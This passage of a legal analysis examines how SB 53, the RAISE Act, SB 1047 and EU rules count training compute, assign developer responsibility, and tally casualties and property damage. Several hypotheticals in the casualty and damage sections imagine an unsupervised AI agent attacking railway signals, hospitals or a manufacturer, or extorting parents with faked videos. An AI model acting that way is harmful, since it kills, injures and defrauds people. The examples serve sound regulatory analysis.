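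Generating a token takes only the forward step, or about two operations per parameter. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens for its own later training, that would add 8 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 1.04 × 10^26. The added compute can be much larger relative to training. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as its initial training, though it calls this an extreme case.

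SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, and in ordinary language generating a dataset isn't training a model. It does mention reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from them straight away. The computing used to generate those answers probably counts as part of reinforcement learning, and it can account for nearly all of the total. By Erben and colleagues' figures, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to learn from it. AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general-purpose model, but a developer that counted only the learning step in a similar system would miss more than 99 percent of the operations.

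This leaves an awkward boundary between similar cases. One developer could let its model learn from its answers as it produces them, while another could save the same answers to a file and fine-tune the model on them a month later. The arithmetic is almost identical, but the second developer has a better argument for not counting the compute used to generate the answers. Erben and colleagues would ask whether the data depends on the current state of the model in training, a sensible test that SB 53 does not include.

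### Merged and modified models

A developer can merge models by averaging their weights, which takes hardly any arithmetic. Suppose it trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, makes two copies, fine-tunes one on biology and the other on programming, using 1.2 × 10^25 operations for each, and then merges them. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add both rounds of fine-tuning, for a total of 1.04 × 10^26 operations. The total under SB 53 is probably the same, because the developer applied both rounds to the same earlier model.

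Compute is harder to count when a developer merges two models that share no training. If each took 6 × 10^25 operations, the European Commission would put the merged model at 1.2 × 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum would also add the two figures if the developer then trained the merged model further, but its brief doesn't cover averaging the models' weights without further training. The Forum treats models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter, as separate models. SB 53 refers to one original training run, but a model merged from two unrelated models has two.

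Erben and colleagues also consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest single figure, 10^25, though they admit that a company could exploit this to hide compute. The European guidelines would add up all ten, for a total of exactly 10^26. That total is not "greater than" SB 53's threshold of 10^26, but any further training of the combined model would push the total over it.

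The word "other" in "other material modifications" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves material modifications, so a developer might argue that a trivial round of fine-tuning doesn't count. But the word "any" before "subsequent fine-tuning" suggests that it does. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model fine-tunes it every month using 1 percent of the original run's compute, the fifth update brings the total above 10^26. Each update might look immaterial, but together they turn a model that is already on sale into a frontier model. Counting all of them is the safer reading. Giving a model web search or other tools adds nothing to the total unless the developer also trains it to use them.

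The developer must also decide whether to count the compute for different versions together. Suppose it makes two versions of the 9.6 × 10^25 model, each with 3 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning. Each version was trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, but the developer used 1.02 × 10^26 across both. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which supports counting each version separately. The European Commission treats a company's later work on a model as part of the same model, which could support adding them together.

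SB 53 uses another phrase, "substantially modified", to set when a developer must publish a new transparency report. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it applies that phrase, but it doesn't have to explain what it regards as a material modification when it counts compute.

### The $100 million test

The cost test that SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act added to the compute threshold didn't depend on what the developer had paid. SB 1047 used "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assessed them. A company that owned its chips would have had to price the compute as if it had rented it, and a fall in prices during training would not have changed the result.

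Running 50,000 chips for 60 days takes 72 million chip-hours. At an average rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $144 million. At $1.25, it would cost $90 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered the model even if it passed 10^26 operations. The run would exceed the bill's $100 million threshold only if the average price were above about $1.39.

A training run could pass one test and fail the other. At $2 per chip-hour, the run at 35 percent utilisation costs the same $144 million as the run at 40 percent, but it falls short of 10^26 operations. A team that managed 60 percent could pass 10^26 in 39 days for about $94 million, which is too little to meet the cost test. SB 1047 would have covered neither model, because it required both tests to be met.

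"Average market price" also left room for argument, since the price of a chip-hour depends on the type of chip and the length of the contract. The New York State Senate's text of the bill as passed was a little tighter, referring to average published prices in the United States. Large customers often negotiate discounts, so using published prices would tend to produce a higher cost and cover more models. The bill also counted only compute for "the final training run", whereas an earlier Senate text had counted compute "used in training a model". The change made it clearer that experiments and abandoned runs didn't count.

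New York also used its $100 million figure to define a large developer. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that a company qualified only if it had also spent more than that in total on compute for frontier models. A model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained to imitate it, was itself a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million, according to the definition quoted in *RTFB the RAISE Act*. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) contrasts this with SB 53, which has no distillation clause or cost test but counts the compute used for later modifications toward a model's total.

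SB 1047 had separate thresholds for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model. Fine-tuning above the same cost but with fewer operations created a "covered model derivative", which the bill also covered. Read literally, the text left a gap below $10 million, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. A model whose safeguards had been removed through $5 million of fine-tuning would have been neither a new covered model nor, under the fine-tuning clause alone, a derivative.

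*Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026) reports that Arizona bill HB 4098 has the same compute, cost and distillation criteria as the original RAISE Act.

### How far off outside estimates can be

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. Epoch AI uses the same two methods as developers when it can find enough detail. For ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image model, it knew the type of chip and that training had taken about 2,500 days of chip time. It assumed 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 operations. For MedBERT, a small medical model, it knew the chip and the training time but not the precision of the numbers, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

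When a company reveals almost nothing about how it trained a model, Epoch AI can estimate the compute from the model's test scores. It looks at how scores rise with compute among models whose compute it knows, then finds the amount that would produce the unknown model's scores. This estimate can be too high if the developer has found a more efficient way to train, because the model will score as well as one trained with more compute.

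Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three labels, and each label has a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The last column shows how high an estimate must be for the whole range to lie above the legal threshold.

| Label | Possible error | Range around an estimate of 10^26 | Estimate needed to clear 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
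| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, as it had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. Epoch AI bases a model's label on the least certain of its compute, parameter and training data figures, so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than the label suggests.

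These ranges are far wider than the 5 or 30 percent at issue in most counting questions. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Those figures are useful for judging roughly how many models the laws cover, but not for determining whether a particular model near the threshold is above it. They also leave out synthetic data, so even a perfect estimate by Epoch AI's method could differ from a total under the European rules.

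SB 53 does little to fill the gap, because it doesn't require transparency reports to state training compute. A developer in California that estimates its model's training compute at 9.6 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to publish the figure or the calculation behind it. By contrast, when a model passes the EU's threshold, its developer must notify the European Commission of the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate.

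## Deciding which developer is covered

A company that trains a model from scratch can count every operation as its own. Many companies instead start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and train it further. The finished model is then the product of two companies' compute. SB 53 uses one definition to count the operations and another to decide which company is responsible for the model.

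### Two definitions read together

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the compute total includes compute used for later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition doesn't require the same company to have trained the original model. A model can therefore pass 10^26 operations even if its latest developer contributed very few of them.

A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the compute threshold.

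The words "intends to use" cover unfinished runs. If a company starts a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 March, it becomes a frontier developer that day. Its budgets and chip contracts would show what it intended. If it cancels the run after 4 × 10^25 operations, it has not used the required amount and no longer intends to, so it probably stops being a frontier developer.

"Has used" is harder to apply. Suppose company A trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and company B fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^24. The total is 1.03 × 10^26, so B's version is a frontier model. If each company counts only the compute it used itself, neither is a frontier developer, and neither has to publish a transparency report. If B also counts A's compute, B is a frontier developer after doing about 5 percent of the training.

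### The Airbnb example

*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Justin Curl, 2025) uses Airbnb as an example of this problem. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train them. Suppose that it trained one Qwen model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and that Airbnb fine-tuned that model for customer service with another 10^22.

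On a cumulative reading, Alibaba's operations count toward Airbnb's total, so Airbnb has trained a frontier model. Its revenue is far above $500 million, so it would be a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a framework for managing the catastrophic risks of a customer service model, and it could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York would also require it to register and pay a share of the new office's costs. Yet Airbnb could not tell whether any of this applied without knowing how many operations Alibaba used, which only Alibaba knows. If Alibaba had used 8 × 10^25, Airbnb would have no duties.

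On an individual reading, Airbnb counts only its own 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. It has no duties, whatever Alibaba's figure is.

The individual reading has a drawback too. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor (coding tools), Harvey (legal tools) and Character.AI (chatbot companions) could fine-tune open-weight models and release near-frontier models with little oversight. If Cursor fine-tuned an Alibaba model that passed the threshold, Alibaba would still be a frontier developer, since the definition isn't limited to American companies. But Alibaba's transparency report would describe the original model, not Cursor's version, and California might struggle to collect a penalty from a company in China.

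### Whether "has used" settles the question

Curl concludes that the original developer's compute seems to count under the statute. That is right for deciding whether the model is a frontier model, but whether Airbnb is a frontier developer depends on the "has used" wording, which Curl doesn't discuss.

The wording favours the individual reading. If inherited compute were enough, anyone who had finished training a frontier model would automatically meet the rest of the definition, and "has used" would add nothing. Courts usually avoid readings that make words redundant. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), also supports this reading. It describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". Access is a looser requirement than use, since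 Airbnb could presumably rent the chips, but the description still concerns the company's own resources.

The state could counter that SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and that leaving a powerful model with no responsible developer would hardly serve them. It could also point out that the compute specification a frontier developer must meet includes the rule about counting the original run.

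Some lawyers read the act even more broadly, although its definition of a frontier developer mentions only training. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, describes the act as covering any company with more than $500 million in revenue that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys" a frontier model, which would include a bank that only offers its customers a licensed chatbot.

The individual reading is better, though no court has ruled on it. It resolves Curl's worry about Airbnb, including the problem of undisclosed compute, because a company needs only its own records to tell whether it is covered. It makes the worry about Cursor and Harvey worse, but the cumulative reading would not fully solve that problem, because a company with revenue of $500 million or less would have only the lighter duties.

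As a compromise, Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting frontier developers to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Someone would have to decide whether a bank with 2,000 AI engineers has a substantial AI development business, and outsiders would have trouble checking the decision. Curl wants the Department of Technology to make the change, but the department can only recommend it to the legislature. New York's office can write rules to implement the state's act, so it could explain whose compute counts, as long as it didn't contradict the act's definition.

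The question will probably come up more often. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says more models could cross the threshold over time, and some will presumably be open-weight.

### Separate thresholds for fine-tuning

SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuning directly. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, a company that spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning was responsible for the resulting model, and below that amount the original developer was responsible. Creating a new covered model also required 3 × 10^25 operations. At a price of $100 million per 10^26 operations, that would have cost $30 million, so the compute condition would have been harder to meet than the cost condition. The cost condition would have mattered only if prices fell by more than two-thirds.

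Earlier versions of the bill used simpler tests. thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes one that treated a fine-tuned model as a derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original's compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes another that used 3 × 10^25 operations with no cost condition.

The European Commission also uses a relative test. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Those duties are generally limited to documenting the modification. The fraction is only a guide to the underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose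 AI models*. If the original model already counts as posing systemic risk, the modifier takes on the heavier duties for such models, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

The table shows how each rule applies to an original model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at $1 per 10^18 operations. In this example, the company fine-tuning it has trained no other large models.

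| Rule | Fine-tuning with 10^22 operations ($10,000) | 3.5 × 10^25 ($35 million) | 5 × 10^25 ($50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, cumulative reading | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53, individual reading | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047 | Original developer responsible | Covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act before amendment | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| European one-third rule | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

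A relative test measures how much of the model is the modifier's own work, which seems a fair basis for assigning responsibility. But it becomes more lenient as the original model gets larger. If the original took 10^27 operations to train, a company could add 3 × 10^26 without crossing the European threshold, which is three times the compute that makes a model a frontier model under California law. A relative test also requires the original developer's compute figure, so it would have the same problem with Qwen. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier that can neither know nor estimate that figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

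SB 1047's fixed number avoided most of that difficulty, but it left the original developer responsible for inexpensive modifications made by strangers. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the California act, similarly asks whether a developer must publish a new transparency report when an unaffiliated third party substantially modifies its model. The original developer may know nothing about the modification, and with open weights the modifier may be anonymous.

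The duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, so it seems not to cover versions that strangers make from downloaded weights. It is less clear whether the duty applies when the developer hosts a customer's fine-tuned version on its own servers, because the developer is then making that version available to a third party.

### Distillation

A distilled model, or "student", usually learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Curl points out that the student can rival the teacher with far less training compute. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 2 × 10^25. The student has its own weights and its own training run, so under SB 53 the teacher's training probably doesn't count towards the student's total. In that case, the student isn't a frontier model, however capable it is. If the developer built the student by fine-tuning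 an existing open-weight model, that model's compute would count, but the teacher's still wouldn't.

Curl warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher model and releasing only a student model distilled from it. This would work only in part, because training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases the teacher. If the company is large, its framework must cover the teacher, and it must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher in-house. But the company would not have to publish a transparency report for the student, which is the model the public uses.

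If a different company trains the student on outputs it bought from the teacher's developer, that company has no duties. Curl suggests that the Department of Technology may need to count the teacher's compute. Counting it would make the student a frontier model, but on the individual reading the company would still have used only 2 × 10^25 operations itself, so the legislature would have to change both definitions to cover it.

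New York's original RAISE Act had a clause for distilled models. The version introduced in the State Senate covered any model distilled from a frontier model, however little the distillation cost. A later Senate print added the $5 million minimum, which would buy 5 × 10^24 operations at the price used above. The student model in the example, at $20 million, would have exceeded that minimum.

But the clause would have covered fewer companies than it appears to, because all the duties fell on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute. A company whose only frontier models were students costing $20 million each would have had to train six of them to qualify. The clause would therefore have covered a company that distilled its own expensive teacher, but not a start-up that distilled another company's.

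The clause also required the student to be smaller than the teacher and to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", a test that is hard to apply to a student that matches its teacher at programming but not at biology. The teacher had to qualify through its own compute and cost, so the clause would not have covered a student of a student.

The 2026 amendment dropped the clause. MultiState concludes that the final act doesn't cover distilled models. That is true of most of them, but the act still covers a distilled model if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations.

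### Subsidiaries and buyers

SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary of a group trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25. The model passes the threshold, but on the individual reading neither subsidiary does. A court might well refuse to let a group avoid the act this way. Refusing would be easier under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's list of definitions does not include "person".

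Sales of models create another gap. Under the original RAISE Act, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties. SB 53 has no such rule, so buying a finished model does not make a company a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. If the company buys the developer instead, the developer remains a frontier developer and the buyer's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

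### The revenue test

The $500 million test uses gross revenue, not profit, and counts affiliates' revenue from any kind of business. A laboratory with $80 million in revenue is a large frontier developer if a retailer with $30 billion in revenue owns it.

An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. The act doesn't define control. Full ownership clearly counts, but it's less clear whether an investor with 30 percent of the shares and two board seats has control. If that investor is a large technology company, whether a small laboratory needs a framework could depend on whether the investor controls it.

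Using the preceding calendar year's revenue delays the heavier duties for fast-growing companies. A laboratory that earns $400 million in 2026 isn't a large frontier developer in 2027, even if its December 2026 sales run at a rate of $900 million a year. If it earns $1 billion in 2027, it becomes one on 1 January 2028. New York requires large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, EconoTimes reports, so a company with revenue close to $500 million would have to know its 2026 total the day after the year ended, before most companies have closed their books.

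The test works worst for a well-funded laboratory with few customers. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earned $20 million. Because investment isn't revenue, the laboratory has only the lighter duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold in the summer of 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, but a company that can pay for such a training run can afford to write a safety framework. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend changes so that the "large" category applies to "well-resourced" developers, a description that fits this laboratory.

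New York's original test would have covered the laboratory, because it would have spent well over $100 million on compute at the price used above. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment narrowed the category of covered developers by replacing this compute-based test with the revenue test. Revenue has the advantage that companies already record it for their accounts, whereas the old test required estimates of market prices. Some proposals would go further and regulate by company rather than by model.

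### What a smaller frontier developer must still do

The laboratory with $20 million in revenue still has several duties in California:

- It must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.
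- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A reasonable statement made in good faith doesn't break this rule, even if it turns out to be wrong.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
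- It must not retaliate against employees who make protected reports, and it must tell the employees covered by the law about their rights.

Unlike a large developer, a smaller frontier developer doesn't have to set up an anonymous reporting channel for staff. The rule against misleading statements may even encourage it to say little about catastrophic risk, since it has no duty to discuss the subject but must be truthful if it does.

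New York's reporting and transparency duties are similar to California's, but New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research on AI models. California has no such exemption, so a Californian university that trained a frontier model would have the same duties as a start-up.

The million-dollar penalties don't apply to these smaller developers, but California's whistleblower protections let an employee sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation. The court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

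## Counting casualties and pricing damage

The casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, counted together, and the damage threshold is more than $1 billion. A frontier developer still has to decide which injuries are serious, which deaths to attribute to the incident and which financial losses count as property losses.

### Which injuries are serious

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses three phrases for harm to people without defining any of them. It uses "serious injury" in the casualty test, "bodily injury" in the list of critical safety incidents, and "serious physical injury" in the 24-hour reporting rule. New York and Illinois copied all three phrases.

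Other laws do define serious injury, but their definitions differ. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, the state's workplace safety rules count an injury as serious if it requires a hospital stay for more than observation or tests, or involves an amputation, the loss of an eye or serious permanent disfigurement. Until 2020 the stay had to last more than 24 hours, according to Nixon Peabody's *California expands Cal/OSHA reporting requirements* (2019). The federal aviation rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) counts injuries that require more than 48 hours in hospital, as well as most broken bones, even without a hospital stay. For road crashes, the Federal Highway Administration uses a list of visible signs, such as deep cuts, broken limbs and unconsciousness at the scene, with no minimum hospital stay.

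Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a railway's signals and two trains collide in a tunnel. Twelve people die and 67 have injuries of various kinds.

| Victims | Number | California workplace rule | The same rule before 2020 | Aviation rule | Road rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Four days in hospital with internal injuries | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One night in hospital for dehydration | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
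| Broken arm, home the same day | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Unconscious at the scene, home the same day | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 54 | 32 | 47 | 57 |

The crash passes the threshold under only two of the four rules, the current workplace rule and the road rule, though those two count different people.

None of these definitions governs SB 53, so a court would start with the ordinary meaning of the words and might look to other laws for help. The workplace rule has the closest wording and also comes from California, but it covers only job-related injuries. California's Penal Code defines "serious bodily injury" in battery cases to include broken bones and loss of consciousness, which would give a count of 57 here. SB 1047's part on autonomous crimes used "great bodily injury", a criminal-law phrase that California juries already apply, but SB 53 has no such link to existing case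 law.

The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway shows how much the cut-off for serious injury can matter. Hospitals saw about 5,500 people. Doctors classed 17 as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill, with vision problems. Most of the others were frightened but unhurt. The critical and severe cases alone total 54, just enough to pass the casualty threshold. If only the critical cases counted as serious injuries, the total including the 14 people who died would be at most 31. If the severe and moderate cases counted too, it would be more than a thousand.

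A court would almost certainly count serious infections as injuries under SB 53, because the law lists biological weapons, which harm people mainly by making them ill. The argument for excluding disease is that SB 53 refers only to "injury", while the workplace rule refers to "injury or illness".

Whether psychological harm counts is less certain. The casualty test leaves out the words "bodily" and "physical", which the act uses elsewhere, and courts tend to assume that legislatures choose different words for a reason. Suppose an AI agent sends hundreds of parents faked videos of their children being held hostage and demands money, and 60 of them develop post-traumatic stress disorder so severe that they can't work. If psychological injury counts, the incident meets the threshold even though no one was physically hurt. A court would probably still require physical harm, because the act pairs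 "serious injury" with death and the existing definitions mostly describe damage to the body. A cautious developer can include severe psychological harm in its estimates and explain in its framework how it counts that harm.

### Deaths that come later

Safety agencies usually set a time limit for linking a death to an accident. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Fatality Definition/Reporting by Mode* (2015) lists 30 days for air and highway accidents but 24 hours for railroads. The railroad limit was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. SB 53 sets no time limit for linking deaths.

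A delayed death usually doesn't change the combined count of dead and seriously injured, because someone who dies weeks after an attack has usually been seriously injured from the start. The fourteenth victim of the Tokyo attack died in 2020, after 25 years of severe disability, which raised the death toll but not the combined count.

Some harms do take years to appear. Suppose a model helps someone build a radiological bomb that exposes 12,000 people to a dose of 0.1 sieverts each. Nobody is ill that day. The International Commission on Radiological Protection puts the added risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5 percent per sievert, which gives:

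12,000 people × 0.1 sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 60 deaths

About one in five Americans dies of cancer, so about 2,400 of the 12,000 people would have died of it anyway. No doctor could tell the 60 extra deaths from the 2,400.

This doesn't prevent a developer from planning, because catastrophic risk concerns what may happen and the definition doesn't require anyone to name the victims. A forecast of 60 deaths is over the threshold. A forecast of 45 still leaves about a one-in-five chance of more than 50 deaths, if each person's risk is independent and the risk estimate is right.

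The same formula gives 60 deaths if 12 million people each receive a ten-thousandth of a sievert, a small fraction of a year's natural background dose. The Commission advises against predicting deaths by multiplying tiny doses by large populations, because the risk at such doses is too uncertain. A developer could reasonably count the first case and leave out the second, but SB 53 has no rule on this.

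Researchers can sometimes estimate the deaths an event caused by comparing the number of people who died with the number expected without it. After Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's power grid in 2017, the official count was 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 over the following months, and the government adopted their figure. A cyberattack that cut off power for weeks could produce a similar gap. Death certificates might record 30 victims while researchers estimated several hundred, and SB 53 doesn't specify which kind of evidence the state may use.

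### One incident or ten

Suppose a group uses a model's expert-level help to make a toxic gas and releases it in ten cities over three months, killing 40 people each time. The attacks kill 400 people in total, but no single attack passes the threshold of 50. They meet the casualty test only if a court treats all ten attacks as a single incident.

Legislators cut the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 text that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed. Courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that lawmakers rejected the broader meaning. The act's liberal-construction clause is weak support for reading the words back in.

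SB 1047 made it easier to add up harm from separate attacks, at least for cyberattacks. A June 2024 draft, quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, counted damage from attacks on critical infrastructure "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". The final bill referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" and didn't define a series. Some press coverage described the threshold as covering a set of closely linked incidents, but that wording is not in the bill. Ten attacks on water systems that killed 40 people each would probably have counted together. The bill's weapons item didn't mention a series, so the ten gas attacks would have been harder to add up.

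Insurance lawyers have argued over a similar question for decades, because policies often set a payment limit or deductible for each "occurrence". Many courts, including California's, generally look to the cause of the losses. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a California appeals court held that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel from one company could be one occurrence if they were all part of one organised scheme. By that reasoning, the ten gas attacks would also be one occurrence. But "scheme" is one of the words that legislators cut from SB 53, so the case may be more useful for explaining the deletion than for supporting the state's position.

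In the insurance litigation over the World Trade Center, the number of occurrences depended on the wording of the policies. The leaseholder, Larry Silverstein, had about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence, and two planes had hit the towers about 17 minutes apart. Some insurers had agreed to a form that treated losses from "one series of similar causes" as one occurrence, and a federal appeals court held that the attack was a single occurrence under that form. Other policies did not define the term. In 2004 a jury found that the attack was two occurrences for nine of the insurers with those policies, which doubled their maximum payment.

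SB 53 is in the position of the policies with no definition, so the following examples can only be guesses at how a court would rule:

- An AI agent corrupts one software update, and systems fail at ten hospitals within an hour. This is probably one incident, because one act caused all the failures at about the same time.
- The agent breaks into ten hospitals one after another over ten weeks and changes its method each time. These are probably ten incidents, even though the agent has one goal throughout.
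- Someone releases an engineered virus once, and it spreads for a year. This is probably one incident, because all the infections go back to one release.

The requirement does less to narrow what developers must plan for than these examples suggest. A group that can kill 40 people in each of ten cities could probably kill more than 50 in one of them, so a developer would usually still have to treat the weapon as a catastrophic risk. The requirement matters more when an attack is naturally limited in size, such as a theft from a bank account, or when the attacks have already happened and the developer must decide what to report.

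### Pricing a cyberattack

SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property" and defines property as "tangible or intangible". DWT's summary of the Illinois law shortens the test to "property damage", which leaves out property that is stolen but not damaged.

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a manufacturer. It destroys machinery, steals money from the company's accounts and halts production for weeks. The company's share price then falls.

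| Loss | Amount | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed equipment | $300 million | Yes, as damage to tangible property |
| Stolen money | $400 million | Yes, as loss of property |
| Lost sales | $900 million | Unclear |
| Fall in the value of shares | $5 billion | No |

The total is $700 million without the lost sales and $1.6 billion with them, so the sales decide whether the attack passes the threshold.

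The better argument is that most lost sales don't count as lost property. A company owns its factory and its bank balance, but not the purchases that customers might have made next month. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court refused to treat a commission that a company had hoped to earn as its property. The case concerned restitution under a different law, but the reasoning applies fairly well here.

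Signed contracts are different because a right to payment under a contract is intangible property. If $350 million of the lost sales were under signed contracts that the attack made worthless, the total would rise to $1.05 billion and pass the threshold.

The state could also argue that the exclusion for equity shows the act counts other purely financial losses, because the legislature would have had no reason to exclude a fall in share prices if only destroyed or stolen things counted. But the exclusion has a purpose even if lost sales never count, which weakens this argument. Shares are property, and their owners lose value when the price falls. The exclusion also prevents some double counting, since a company's share price falls partly because investors expect its sales to fall.

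The July wording was "rights in money or property". The final text dropped "rights", which could suggest a narrower meaning, but added "intangible", which suggests a broader one.

Even if lost sales count in principle, a court might count only the profit on them, because a manufacturer that sells less also spends less on materials. At a profit margin of 30 percent, the $900 million in sales would yield $270 million in profit, bringing the total damage to $970 million. At 40 percent, the profit would be $360 million and the total $1.06 billion. The damage passes the threshold only if the margin is above one-third.

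### What the equity exclusion covers

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the equity exclusion as an exemption for "risks that would result in loss of the value of equity". Taken literally, that description would exempt nearly any large attack on a listed company. The act's narrower wording excludes only the fall in share value from the damage total, so the example still has at least $700 million of damage.

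The exclusion also applies only to equity. If the manufacturer's bonds lost $1.2 billion in value because investors feared a default, the state could argue that bondholders had lost property and that nothing in the act excludes their loss. Similarly, if a radiological bomb contaminated one district, the cleanup cost would count, but the act has no rule for any value lost by homes a mile away that no radiation had reached.

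### Choosing a price

A developer that knows which property counts still has to value it, and SB 53 doesn't specify a measure of value. The destroyed machinery might have cost $300 million to buy, be worth $120 million second-hand and cost $380 million to replace. Compared with using the purchase price, using replacement cost would add $80 million to the total, and using second-hand value would take off $180 million.

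The valuation date can matter as much as the method. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, mostly ether, from the exchange Bybit. The price of ether fell by nearly half over the next seven weeks, so the same tokens would have been worth less than $800 million in early April, below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Courts usually value stolen property at the time of the theft, which would put the loss above the threshold. But SB 53 doesn't specify a date, or whether money the victim later recovers should be subtracted from the total.

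Damage from copied data is even harder to price. If an AI agent copies a rival laboratory's model weights, the laboratory still has them but loses exclusive control. Trade secrets are property, so the theft probably counts as property damage. The laboratory might value the weights at the $800 million it spent on training or at the several billion dollars it expected to earn from them. The higher figure would again raise the problem of lost sales.

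### How far real estimates differ

Estimates of real losses often combine items that SB 53 may treat differently. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, spread worldwide and made the data on infected computers unrecoverable. The usual estimate of total damage, from the White House, is more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck was one of the largest victims. In its 2017 annual report, Merck put lost sales at about $260 million and other costs, such as repairs and disrupted manufacturing, at $285 million after some insurance payments. In its lawsuit against its insurers, it claimed about $1.4 billion. The amount Merck claimed from insurers would pass SB 53's threshold on its own, but the costs other than lost sales in its annual report are less than a third of that threshold.

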